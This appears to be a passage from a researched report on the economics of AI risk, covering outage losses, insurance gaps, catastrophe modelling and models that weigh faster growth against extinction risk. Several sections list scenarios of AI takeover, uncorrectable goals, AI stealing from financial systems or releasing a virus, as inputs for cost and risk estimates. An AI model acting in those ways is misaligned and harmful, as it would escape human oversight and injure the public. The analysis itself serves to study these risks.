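Most companies that build AI products keep a working backup with a second provider, according to Trout and colleagues. The backup protects them from an outage at one provider if the other has enough spare capacity. If three providers each carry a third of the load and one fails, the other two have to handle 50 percent more load. A backup doesn't help if both providers run in the same cloud region and that region fails, or if an attack works on both models.

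The speed of AI development reduces some of these risks. Developers replace much of their AI software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread and cause harm than a toxic building material does. But a new model can also create a risk that did not exist the month before. Anthropic's Mythos found so many security flaws that Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. If attackers had had the same ability, the hazard would have risen for every firm that uses a browser, whether or not it used AI.

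### A month without most AI services

The $2.8 billion estimate assumes that losses are proportional to the work interrupted. That assumption can be badly wrong when other work depends on what AI does.

Suppose that AI services make up 5 percent of an economy's spending on inputs, and that 80 percent of them disappear for a month. The proportional estimate of lost output is 5% × 80% = 4 percent of that month's GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between AI services and everything else is 0.5, and nobody can move other workers or equipment to the interrupted work, output relative to normal is

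1 ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.2 + 0.95) = 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.833.

The loss is 17 percent of the month's output, or 1.4 percent of a year's. For a $30 trillion economy, that is about $420 billion, compared with $100 billion from the proportional estimate.

| AI services lost | Proportional estimate | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
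| 80% | 4.0% | 7.7% | 17% | 38% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 14% | 49% | 82% |

All figures are losses of output during the outage. The elasticity hardly matters in a mild outage but matters more than anything else in a severe one. Nobody has measured it for AI services over a period as short as a month.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) explains this pattern. When a change is too large for Hulten's theorem, an input's effect on output depends on its share of spending, how easily firms can substitute other inputs, how industries supply each other and how freely workers and equipment can move. If inputs are complements, the scarce one becomes more valuable as it runs out. In the example, AI services would account for 21 percent of spending by the end if prices could adjust. Losing 1 percent of the remaining services would then reduce the remaining output by about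 0.21 percent, compared with 0.05 percent at the start. Baqaee and Farhi find that such effects magnify bad shocks and dampen good ones.

The 17 percent loss also depends heavily on the assumption that no other inputs can move to the interrupted work. If people could do that work at the same cost as AI, shifting 1 percent of all the economy's inputs to it would cut the loss to 8 percent, and the best possible reallocation would cut it to exactly 4 percent. The loss therefore ranges from the proportional estimate of 4 percent, if workers can switch immediately, to 17 percent, if none can.

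But AI is often much cheaper than the people it replaces. If people cost ten times as much for the same work, as in the law firm's contract reviews, even the best reallocation leaves a loss of about 14.5 percent. It would also require moving 5 percent of the economy's other inputs within days. Cheap AI therefore makes manual backup less practical, even if former staff still remember how to do the work.

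In 2026, AI's share of output is well below 5 percent. At a share of 0.8 percent, losing 80 percent of AI services for a month would cost about 3 percent of that month's output under the strict assumptions, or nearly $80 billion in the United States. This estimate is almost certainly too high today, because most firms still employ people who did the same work without AI a year or two ago.

### Who pays

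Insurers would pay for only a small part of such a loss. An outage at a supplier falls under contingent business interruption insurance, which usually has a waiting period. CyberCube's *Stress Testing the Cloud* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 that lasted 15 to 16 hours and affected companies including Snapchat, Coinbase and Venmo. Most policies had waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours, though some went up to 24. If cover begins when the waiting period ends, a firm that lost 16 hours of business could claim for eight hours with an 8-hour waiting period, four with a 12-hour period and none with a 24-hour period. Small differences in outage length can therefore greatly change insured losses.

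For other AI failures, it is often unclear whether a policy applies. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that do not mention AI, such as cyber, professional liability and general liability insurance. Insurers have not charged for this risk, which they call silent cover, and often cannot tell how much of it they hold. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another, only a fifth of businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so they are only weak evidence that underwriters are too relaxed.

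The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re finds that the same policies often do not address losses from false AI output, discriminatory decisions or contaminated training data, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. In its view, firms may have no cover, whereas Trout and colleagues see insurers covering a risk they have not priced. Both can be right, because courts will decide many of these cases only after a loss. AI companies often limit their liability by contract, so if the insurer does not pay, the firm using the AI usually bears the loss.

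Insurers are now responding to this uncertainty by excluding AI from coverage. According to Trout and colleagues, US regulators have approved over 80 percent of the exclusion forms that insurers have filed. Some policies are written specifically for AI, but they pay at most $50 million. Insurers also often exclude failures at the model provider because these would produce too many claims at once, which leaves a firm insured against its own AI's mistakes but not against the failures most likely to affect everyone.

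Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. They suggest an arrangement like the one for US nuclear power, where insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Taxpayers or the firms themselves would then bear most of the cost of the $420 billion outage.

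### The Lloyd's and Cambridge method

Insured claims leave out most of what an economy loses, so Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies also estimate GDP at risk, the total shortfall from baseline GDP over five years. If baseline GDP is 100 every year, and actual GDP is 98, 99 and 99.5 in the first three years and then returns to 100, GDP at risk is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

Lloyd's (2023) applied this method to a hypothetical cyberattack on the world's payment systems. Attackers hide malicious code in a routine update to financial software, which spreads to tens of thousands of networks. Customers cannot pay, banks cannot clear payments, and repairs take months. The model has three levels of severity.

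| Severity | Probability | World GDP lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | about $9 trillion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

Lloyd's gives the losses for the mildest and most severe versions of the attack, and a probability-weighted average of $3.5 trillion across all versions. These figures imply a loss of about $9 trillion for the middle version. The average is close to the lowest loss because the mildest version accounts for 84 percent of the total probability. The average assumes that an attack happens, so multiplying it by the combined probability of an attack, 3.94 percent, gives the expected loss, which Lloyd's rounds to $140 billion.

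Lloyd's describes these probabilities as the chance of an attack within five years, but also calls the major attack a 1-in-30-year event. A 1-in-30-year event has a 3.3 percent chance of happening each year and about a 16 percent chance over five years. If 3.32 percent covers five years, the attack is a 1-in-150-year event. If it is an annual probability, the expected loss of $140 billion is already a yearly average, and an analyst comparing it with other annual losses should not divide it by five. The published figures do not show which is right, so the expected loss could be wrong by a factor of five.

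The probability is also hard to justify. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the scenario requires several unprecedented attacks to succeed at once against separate systems. The British government modelled an attack on a single network and considered even that a remote possibility. The $3.5 trillion figure is more useful for testing whether banks and governments could cope than for calculating an expected loss.

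Lloyd's and Cambridge have modelled other events the same way. Lloyd's (2024) estimates a loss of $13.6 trillion from a pandemic, and Insurance Post's *Lloyd's predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss* reports the estimate for a solar storm. The scenario closest to an AI failure may be an economic stagnation that begins when a key industry suddenly collapses, for which Lloyd's (2024) estimates a loss of $5.2 trillion. The series appears to have no AI scenario. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging Cambridge, Verisk and other modellers to start building one, as a British parliamentary committee had earlier.

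Unlike the payments scenario, an AI scenario would have to specify a growth path. Payment systems will handle about as much of the economy in 2030 as in 2025, but AI might do 4 percent or 30 percent of labour's tasks by then. The method also does not work for events such as human extinction, after which there is no recovery to measure.

### Can $100 billion of damage cost trillions?

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of US GDP over five years. They cite two Cambridge studies of cyberattacks, a 2014 study of sabotaged business software and a 2015 study of an attack on the US power grid, but do not calculate the loss for AI.

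They explain how it might happen. After the disaster, insurers exclude AI from their policies. Lenders and purchasing departments that require insurance then stop approving AI projects, regulators intervene, and investors withdraw. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers stopped covering terrorism. Airlines could not fly and major construction projects halted because their contracts required insurance that no longer existed.

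The ratio of total to direct loss in that example is much smaller than the warning suggests. Trout and colleagues put the direct loss of life and property at $56 billion in 2026 dollars and the total loss at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. For COVID-19, they cite over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States and $20 trillion in total, a ratio of about two. Both ratios are far below the 30 needed to turn $100 billion into $3 trillion, although 2.7 may be too low for a disaster without the government help that limited the damage in 2001.

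A loss of $3 trillion over five years means US GDP stays about 2 percent below its baseline throughout. If the cause is that firms stop using AI, the loss cannot be much larger than what AI was adding, unless the shock also causes an ordinary recession. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds only 1.6 percent to GDP by 2030, so even abandoning it completely would not cause a loss this large. In the substantial scenario, AI adds 8.3 percent, and losing a quarter of that would be enough. The warning is implausible for an economy that uses as little AI as today's, but more plausible as AI adds more to output.

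Trout and colleagues also estimate what poor insurance would cost even without a disaster. They start with a US economy of $30 trillion that grows 2 percent a year for ten years, to $36.6 trillion. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise this by 5.4 percent, or $1.97 trillion. It scales its estimate by an index of each country's readiness for AI, on which the United States scores 0.77 out of 1. Trout and colleagues assume that poor insurance would lower the score to 0.71 and good insurance would raise it to 0.79. The difference of 0.08 is 10.4 percent of 0.77, and the same share of $1.97 trillion is $205 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

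This is a difference of about 0.5 percent in a single year's GDP, a decade from now. The result depends entirely on the two assumed scores. Trout and colleagues attribute the change to the part of the index that covers regulation and ethics, which makes up a quarter of the score. Insurers would therefore have to move that part by about a third of its range, which seems like a lot for one industry. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which made the estimate and stands to gain if the market for AI insurance grows.

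### What insurers have quantified

AI losses are still small or hard to identify. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports that AI rose from tenth to second place in the insurer's 2026 survey of business risks, yet there are still few confirmed AI losses. AI probably contributed to many cyberattacks and business failures in which nobody can prove its role. Claims data could therefore understate the risk by an unknown amount.

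The other published evidence is mostly rankings and categories. In a Lloyd's Market Association survey, underwriters rated claims against professionals such as lawyers and accountants as having the highest potential impact (*LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*, 2026). The survey had 144 respondents (CIR Magazine, *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*). Their ranking can help decide which policies to examine first, but it does not include a probability or a total loss.

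CyberCube (2026) announced in September that it had divided AI losses into six "event families":

- legal disputes over how developers trained or designed a model
- wrong information that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that the AI carries out itself
- physical damage
- criminals' use of AI
- failures of AI suppliers

A modeller can build an event catalogue from these categories, but then needs a frequency and a loss for each event.

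AI's share of output is a useful starting point for only some of these categories. It is a reasonable measure of economic exposure to supplier failures, because the loss comes from interrupted work, but a poor measure for legal disputes. Laux and colleagues report that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over training Claude on pirated books. That liability arose from the copying, regardless of how much work Claude went on to do. Similarly, an AI agent that handles a tiny part of a power company's work could cause damage worth many times what the company pays for it.

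In an analysis prompted by Mythos, CyberCube used its models to estimate a 25 percent chance that claims across cyber insurance will exceed insurers' plans by 10 percent of premiums, and a 10 percent chance that they will do so by 20 percent. In 2023, Lloyd's cited forecasts that cyber premiums would reach $13–25 billion by 2025, so 20 percent would be about $3–5 billion. That is about a thousandth of the $3.5 trillion in the payments scenario, partly because insurance covers so little of what an economy would lose. CyberCube's estimates include all causes of cyber claims and do not separate out AI.

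### Why risk may not rise in proportion to AI's share

Doubling AI use quadruples expected loss only if the number of incidents also doubles. The only published attempt to measure how incidents change with use suggests that they rise more slowly.

Trout and colleagues combined reports in a public incident database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of AI incidents. They compared it with an index of AI use based on users, messages, computing and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. If that relationship holds, doubling AI use raises incidents by about 37 percent. If the value affected by each incident also doubles and the fraction lost stays the same, expected loss rises 2.7-fold, compared with fourfold if incidents doubled along with use.

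The ratio still falls under most changes to the method. Trout and colleagues removed each data source in turn, then every pair, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 cases. In the exception, they removed both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

This is still weak evidence that AI has become safer. It rests on only three yearly data points, and the incident index mixes actual harm with blocked content, banned accounts and lawsuits that may fail. Journalists may also stop reporting incidents that have become routine, and companies have good reasons to hide failures of their internal systems. The one comparison that uses a single company's data is much less encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so moderation actions and reports per message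 fell by only 12 percent. Better detection may explain part of the rise in moderation.

The index also excludes the cost of each incident, which appears to be rising. An early case involved an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, while recent lawsuits concern deaths. If the average incident became more than five times as expensive between 2023 and 2025, the loss per unit of use rose despite the 80 percent fall in frequency.

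Better backups can reduce the loss from an AI outage even when AI's share of spending rises. In the outage example, doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent raises the loss from 17 to 29 percent of the month's output. If backups also limit the fall in AI services to 50 percent instead of 80, the loss is only 9 percent, about half the original. This depends on firms paying for spare capacity they hardly ever use, and on providers having enough of it when everyone switches at once.

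Concentration, by contrast, increases the loss. Suppose AI services are 5 percent of spending, the elasticity is 0.5 and eight providers each supply a tenth of the services. If each provider fails for a month at a different time, each failure costs 0.55 percent of a month's output, or 4.4 percent in total. If all eight rely on the same cloud company and fail together, the loss is 17 percent of a month's output, almost four times as large, even though the number of provider failures and AI's share of output are the same.

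## Weighing faster growth against irreversible disaster

A disaster that ended human control of AI, or human life, might be irreversible. Economists therefore compare a future in which AI makes people much richer but may cause such a disaster with one in which growth stays slow and safe. Their answers range from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to rejecting a chance of 1 in 50,000. The answers differ mostly because economists make different assumptions about how much people who are already rich gain from becoming richer.

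### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider disasters short of extinction. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may prove harmful. If it does, some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back and suffer damage every year in proportion to the technology's productivity. Disinformation, for example, does more harm when the AI producing it is more capable.

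In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year. Each year without a disaster therefore slightly lowers the probability that one is coming, and after 40 such years it has fallen to 3.3 percent.

A planner who maximises output minus damage should let a sector switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)].

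Q_N and Q_O are what the sector produces this year with the new and old technologies, which improve at rates g_N and g_O. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance that it arrives in any given year if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck (50 percent in the example). The bracket is the loss if the sector gets stuck, which is all the output it would have had from the old technology, plus yearly damage of d times its new output, minus the new output itself. The discount rate ρ is 4 percent.

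Suppose a sector has d = 3 after 40 quiet years, and its old technology improves 2 percent a year. If the new technology improves 2.6 percent a year, switching gains 0.27 times the sector's old output and has an expected cost of 0.19, so the sector should switch. If the new technology improves 3.8 percent a year, the gain is 1.05 but the expected cost is 1.72, so the sector should wait.

Faster improvement multiplies the gain by four and the expected cost by nine. The cost rises partly because the technology is more productive by then and so does more damage, but more because the damage grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. Each dollar of yearly damage counts as 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038) = $500 in total, compared with $71 for the slower technology. Waiting also sacrifices little value, because output in the distant future matters almost as much as output now.

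Applying the rule to every sector, with d spread evenly between one and five, gives these adoption paths:

| Quiet years so far | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors using a technology that improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using one that improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

The faster technology gets an earlier start in the safest sectors, then falls behind after about 22 years.

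This result does not hold in general. The gap is so wide because the 3.8 percent growth rate is close to the 4 percent discount rate. If growth reaches 4 percent, discounted output becomes infinite, so the model cannot represent explosive growth at an ordinary discount rate. The result also requires the damage to exceed the technology's benefits. Otherwise, faster growth can justify faster adoption.

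The most doubtful assumption is that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, which would let a planner learn by waiting without risking harm from it. If people discover harms mainly through use, a planner who waits learns little, and a trial in a few sectors may be better than a general delay. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying such experiments.

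Their case for regulation is stronger. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and the sectors where it could do the most harm may adopt it first if they are also the most profitable. Sector-specific taxes could correct this, but setting them requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

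### When to stop a dangerous source of growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In the model, society runs an advanced AI for T years. Each year the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and everyone dies with probability δ (the hazard rate). If humanity survives, society then switches the AI off and keeps its new level of consumption forever.

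Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g. It also puts everyone's life at risk, and the cost of that depends on what a year of life is worth. US estimates put it at around $250,000, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Calling this ratio v, the expected loss is δ × v, so society should continue until

v = g ÷ δ.

The ratio v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them but being alive matters at least as much. With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year, society should stop when v reaches 10.

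The time v takes to reach 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to today's. Consumption must then rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to reach 10, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

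If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Utility is 6 now and stays below 7 however rich people become. Then v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

| Curvature (γ) | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
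| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g ÷ δ is 5, which is already below today's v of 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. The cutoff is a hazard of 1.7 percent a year. With a curvature of 1, a hazard of 1 percent would justify running the AI for 40 years. Jones chose both hazard rates as illustrations, and no existing evidence could distinguish 1 percent from 2.

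### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk. Society either adopts AI permanently, with a single chance that everyone dies at once, or goes without it and the economy continues to grow 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
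|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 7.1 percent. Infinite consumption would raise utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of up to one in seven if the economy would otherwise never grow. But after discounting, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

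Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year, half of which is the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent. A constant stream of wellbeing is then worth a third more, which alone justifies a 25 percent risk of disaster.

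The comparison favours AI because it assumes that medicine would never make the same progress without advanced AI. If ordinary research would halve the death rate a few decades later, the benefit of AI would be only the lower death rate during those decades.

### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for disasters that come later. They describe four steps: transformative AI arrives, takes over the main decisions, has goals that conflict with human welfare, or starts with good goals but cannot correct them when circumstances change. If the probabilities are p₁ to p₄, each conditional on the previous steps, the chance of catastrophe is

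p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

If every probability is 50 percent, the probability of doom is 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 percent. The total is almost the same if arrival is certain, takeover and bad goals each have a 30 percent chance, and bad goals have a 50 percent chance of being uncorrectable. Prosperity is much more likely in one case than in the other, so a single probability of doom is not enough to base a decision on. The paper presents these inputs as illustrations.

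The paper then calculates what a planner would tolerate. Growth is 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover. The next table uses 30 percent growth with a takeover and a 3 percent discount rate.

| Curvature | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest tolerable date, if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
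| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner consider a utility curvature of 1.5 realistic and conclude that society should not build transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. A curvature of 1 or less reverses this conclusion, because utility then has no upper limit.

The starting level of consumption matters just as much but gets far less attention. The model measures consumption in multiples of the subsistence level, and the results in its tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, subsistence would be little more than a dollar a year. At that starting level, with a curvature of 1.5, people already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's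 models.

Recalculating the 0.28 percent figure with other starting points gives very different answers:

| Consumption today, relative to subsistence | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest tolerable risk, curvature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 47,000 times | 432 | 0.28% |
| 50 times | 12 | 9% |
| 16 times | 6 | 16% |

The paper's qualitative conclusion still holds, since a planner with bounded utility would still reject many of the risks that AI researchers and executives have named. But the requirement for near-perfect safety comes largely from the starting value.

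### What a 1 percent risk of death is worth

These models address whether to use AI at all. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, instead assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than the average annual GDP per person of $85,000. If the danger lies within the next 10 to 20 years, spreading that sum over the period comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income each year.

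Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when faced with a death risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison suggests how much people will sacrifice in an emergency, though Jones doesn't claim that the amount was right.

Willingness to pay is only an upper limit on spending, because money may not remove the risk. In the model's baseline, people care only about their own lives, and the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Research can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

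To test this, Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk (0 to 2 percent), the fraction of that risk that could be removed (0 to 100 percent), the value of life ($5 million to $15 million), the length of the dangerous period (5 to 20 years), and the effectiveness of spending.

| Simulations | Average recommended spending, share of GDP | Runs that recommend nothing | Runs that recommend at least 1% |
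|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present population | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

These recommendations are inconsistent with the value of life used to derive them. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 each year for ten years costs $134,000 a person. By the model's formula, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The draft appears to count ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost. Counting all ten years in the cost would cut the baseline recommendation to zero, and the recommended spending would be 15.8 percent only if the risk were 10 percent. The same mismatch inflates the simulation results.

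The case for spending much more than today does not depend on that model. At $10 million for each of 340 million American lives, $1 billion of research pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.00003 percentage points. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of about 0.00001 percentage points. Research could easily be three times as effective as that while the field is small, and Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only $50 million on catastrophic AI risk in 2020. But nobody has measured how much research lowers the risk, and the result depends more on that than on the exact value of a life.

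Growiec and Prettner report an even higher willingness to pay. With a curvature of 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption forever to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The figure is so high because the payment protects an economy that grows 30 percent a year without end. At that rate, people who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would return to their starting level within seven years. The figure is a poor guide to what people in today's economy could afford.

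### Dollar values for loss of control

Risk analysts sometimes want to estimate the monetary cost of a disaster. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) do this for 12 published scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They use the estimates to compare the scenarios' severity and do not assign probabilities.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | How they reached it |
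|---|---|---|
| AI steals from financial systems | $3 billion | The scenario mentions "billions of dollars" |
| Email assistants make people distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs if 1% more US adults had an anxiety disorder |
| AI causes long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | Value of 5–15% of US and EU electricity for three months |
| A security AI paralyses US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country |
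| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Cost of COVID-19 |
| AI releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | 25–35% of people die, at $50,000 each |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | Average of an older estimate and the world's total wealth |

The cost estimates for the two biological attacks differ eightfold, mainly because one scenario describes chaos and the other a significant number of deaths. The infrastructure estimate is the midpoint between $1.3 trillion, based on Hurricane Sandy, and $25.4 trillion, based on Hurricane Maria. The upper figure assumes that the damage to the United States would be as large relative to its GDP as Puerto Rico's was.

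The value assigned to a life matters most. Stix and colleagues use $50,000, from a 2004 book by Richard Posner, while Jones uses $10 million, 200 times as much. At Jones's value, the lethal virus would cost $24,000 trillion. His figure is American and too high for a world where most people earn far less, but $50,000 is less than an average American consumes in a year.

The extinction estimate equals less than five years of world GDP, which is hard to accept as the value of everything people will ever have. It is also inconsistent with the virus estimate, since 8 billion deaths at $50,000 each come to $400 trillion, not the $600 trillion that Posner calculated. The other half of the average, world wealth, includes buildings and shares but not the value of the people who own them. Multiplying a 1 percent chance of extinction by $543.5 trillion gives an expected loss of $5.4 trillion, but valuing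 each life at $10 million would raise that to $800 trillion. Analysts can use figures of this kind to rank scenarios roughly, but not to calculate a reliable expected loss.

### If hazard rises with use

None of the models so far requires AI's share of output. Jones's models and most of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios take the growth rate and the hazard as separate inputs. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, total damage rises with the number of sectors that adopt the technology, but the chance of a disaster does not. A modeller who wants to use AI task share has to specify how both growth and hazard depend on it.

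Jones's stopping rule shows how much this choice matters. Suppose full use of AI gives 10 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent a year, and half as much use gives 5 percent growth. With a curvature of 2, the results for half use are:

| How hazard depends on use | Hazard at half use | Growth ÷ hazard | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 5 | Society never starts | 0 | 0 |
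| Up 37% for each doubling | 0.73% | 6.8 | 1.12 times today's | 2.3 | 1.7% |
| In proportion | 0.5% | 10 | 1.57 times | 9 | 4.4% |
| With the square of use | 0.25% | 20 | 3 times | 22 | 5.3% |

If hazard is proportional to use, halving AI use doubles the time needed to reach a given level of consumption but leaves the total risk unchanged. If hazard rises with the square of use, halving use also halves the total risk, so society could reach 1.57 times today's consumption with a risk of 2.2 percent instead of 4.4 percent. If the AI's existence creates the hazard regardless of use, halving use is the worst choice, because people bear the full hazard for half the growth. The second row uses the rate at which reported AI incidents seem to have risen with use since 2023. Those incidents were mostly minor, so they are poor evidence about the risk of extinction.

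The task shares can be taken from the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. By 2030, AI does 2.5 times as many of labour's tasks in their extreme scenario as in their substantial one, and it adds about four times as much to growth in the final year. If hazard is proportional to task share, the extreme scenario yields more growth per unit of hazard. If hazard rises with the square of the share, it is 6.25 times as high in the extreme scenario, which then yields less growth per unit of hazard than the substantial one.

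This calculation also shows a weakness in the stopping rule. In a task-based model, growth fades once AI runs out of tasks to take over, but the hazard may continue for as long as AI keeps doing those tasks. Society also can't switch the AI off and keep the higher consumption, because the AI is doing the work. If AI instead runs forever, with a constant yearly hazard and 10 percent growth, the highest hazard worth accepting in Jones's second model, with a curvature of 2, is about 0.1 percent a year. The stopping rule accepts ten times that yearly hazard for four and a half years.

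Growiec and Prettner model a hazard that rises with consumption, since a larger economy run by AI may have more dangerous side effects. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. With a curvature of 1.5, they find that society should never accept this hazard, because the tolerable strength of the link was too small for their numerical method to distinguish from zero. In another version, the hazard approaches a ceiling as consumption rises. The highest acceptable ceiling is 0.009 percent a year with a curvature of 1.5 and 1.7 percent with a curvature of 1. Their high starting consumption affects these results too. In the second version, it puts the hazard at 90 percent of its ceiling from the first day, so the hazard is almost constant.

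### The option to wait

As Jones acknowledges, his 2023 models don't include the option of waiting to make AI safer. Adding that option can make waiting the better choice even when the gamble is worth taking. With 10 percent growth and a curvature of 2, a planner would accept a one-time risk of 3 percent. Waiting a year would still be better if it lowered the risk to less than about 2.86 percent, a reduction of about a twentieth.

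Pauses look less attractive in other settings. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds 2 percent growth without AI and a six-month pause to Jones's first model. Growth without AI makes the planner more cautious, and in the most affected case the ideal period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. The pause lowers the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Its effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.3 percent, and it helps only when curvature is low. Houlden later found that an error in a separate calculation of the ideal pause length had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

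A pause in development also leaves the danger from models already in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the hazard of keeping a model in use, which accumulates every month, from the hazard of moving to a more capable one. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds to the first hazard and leaves the second unchanged unless safety research during the extra time reduces it. Suppose existing models create a hazard of 0.1 percent a month and further development will add 20 percent. A year's pause adds 1.2 percentage points, so it lowers the total hazard only if the year's research cuts the later 20 points by more than 1.2.

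In Gan's scenario, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 percent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the group's other judgements. The scenario shows what a pause must achieve, but it is not evidence that a pause would succeed.

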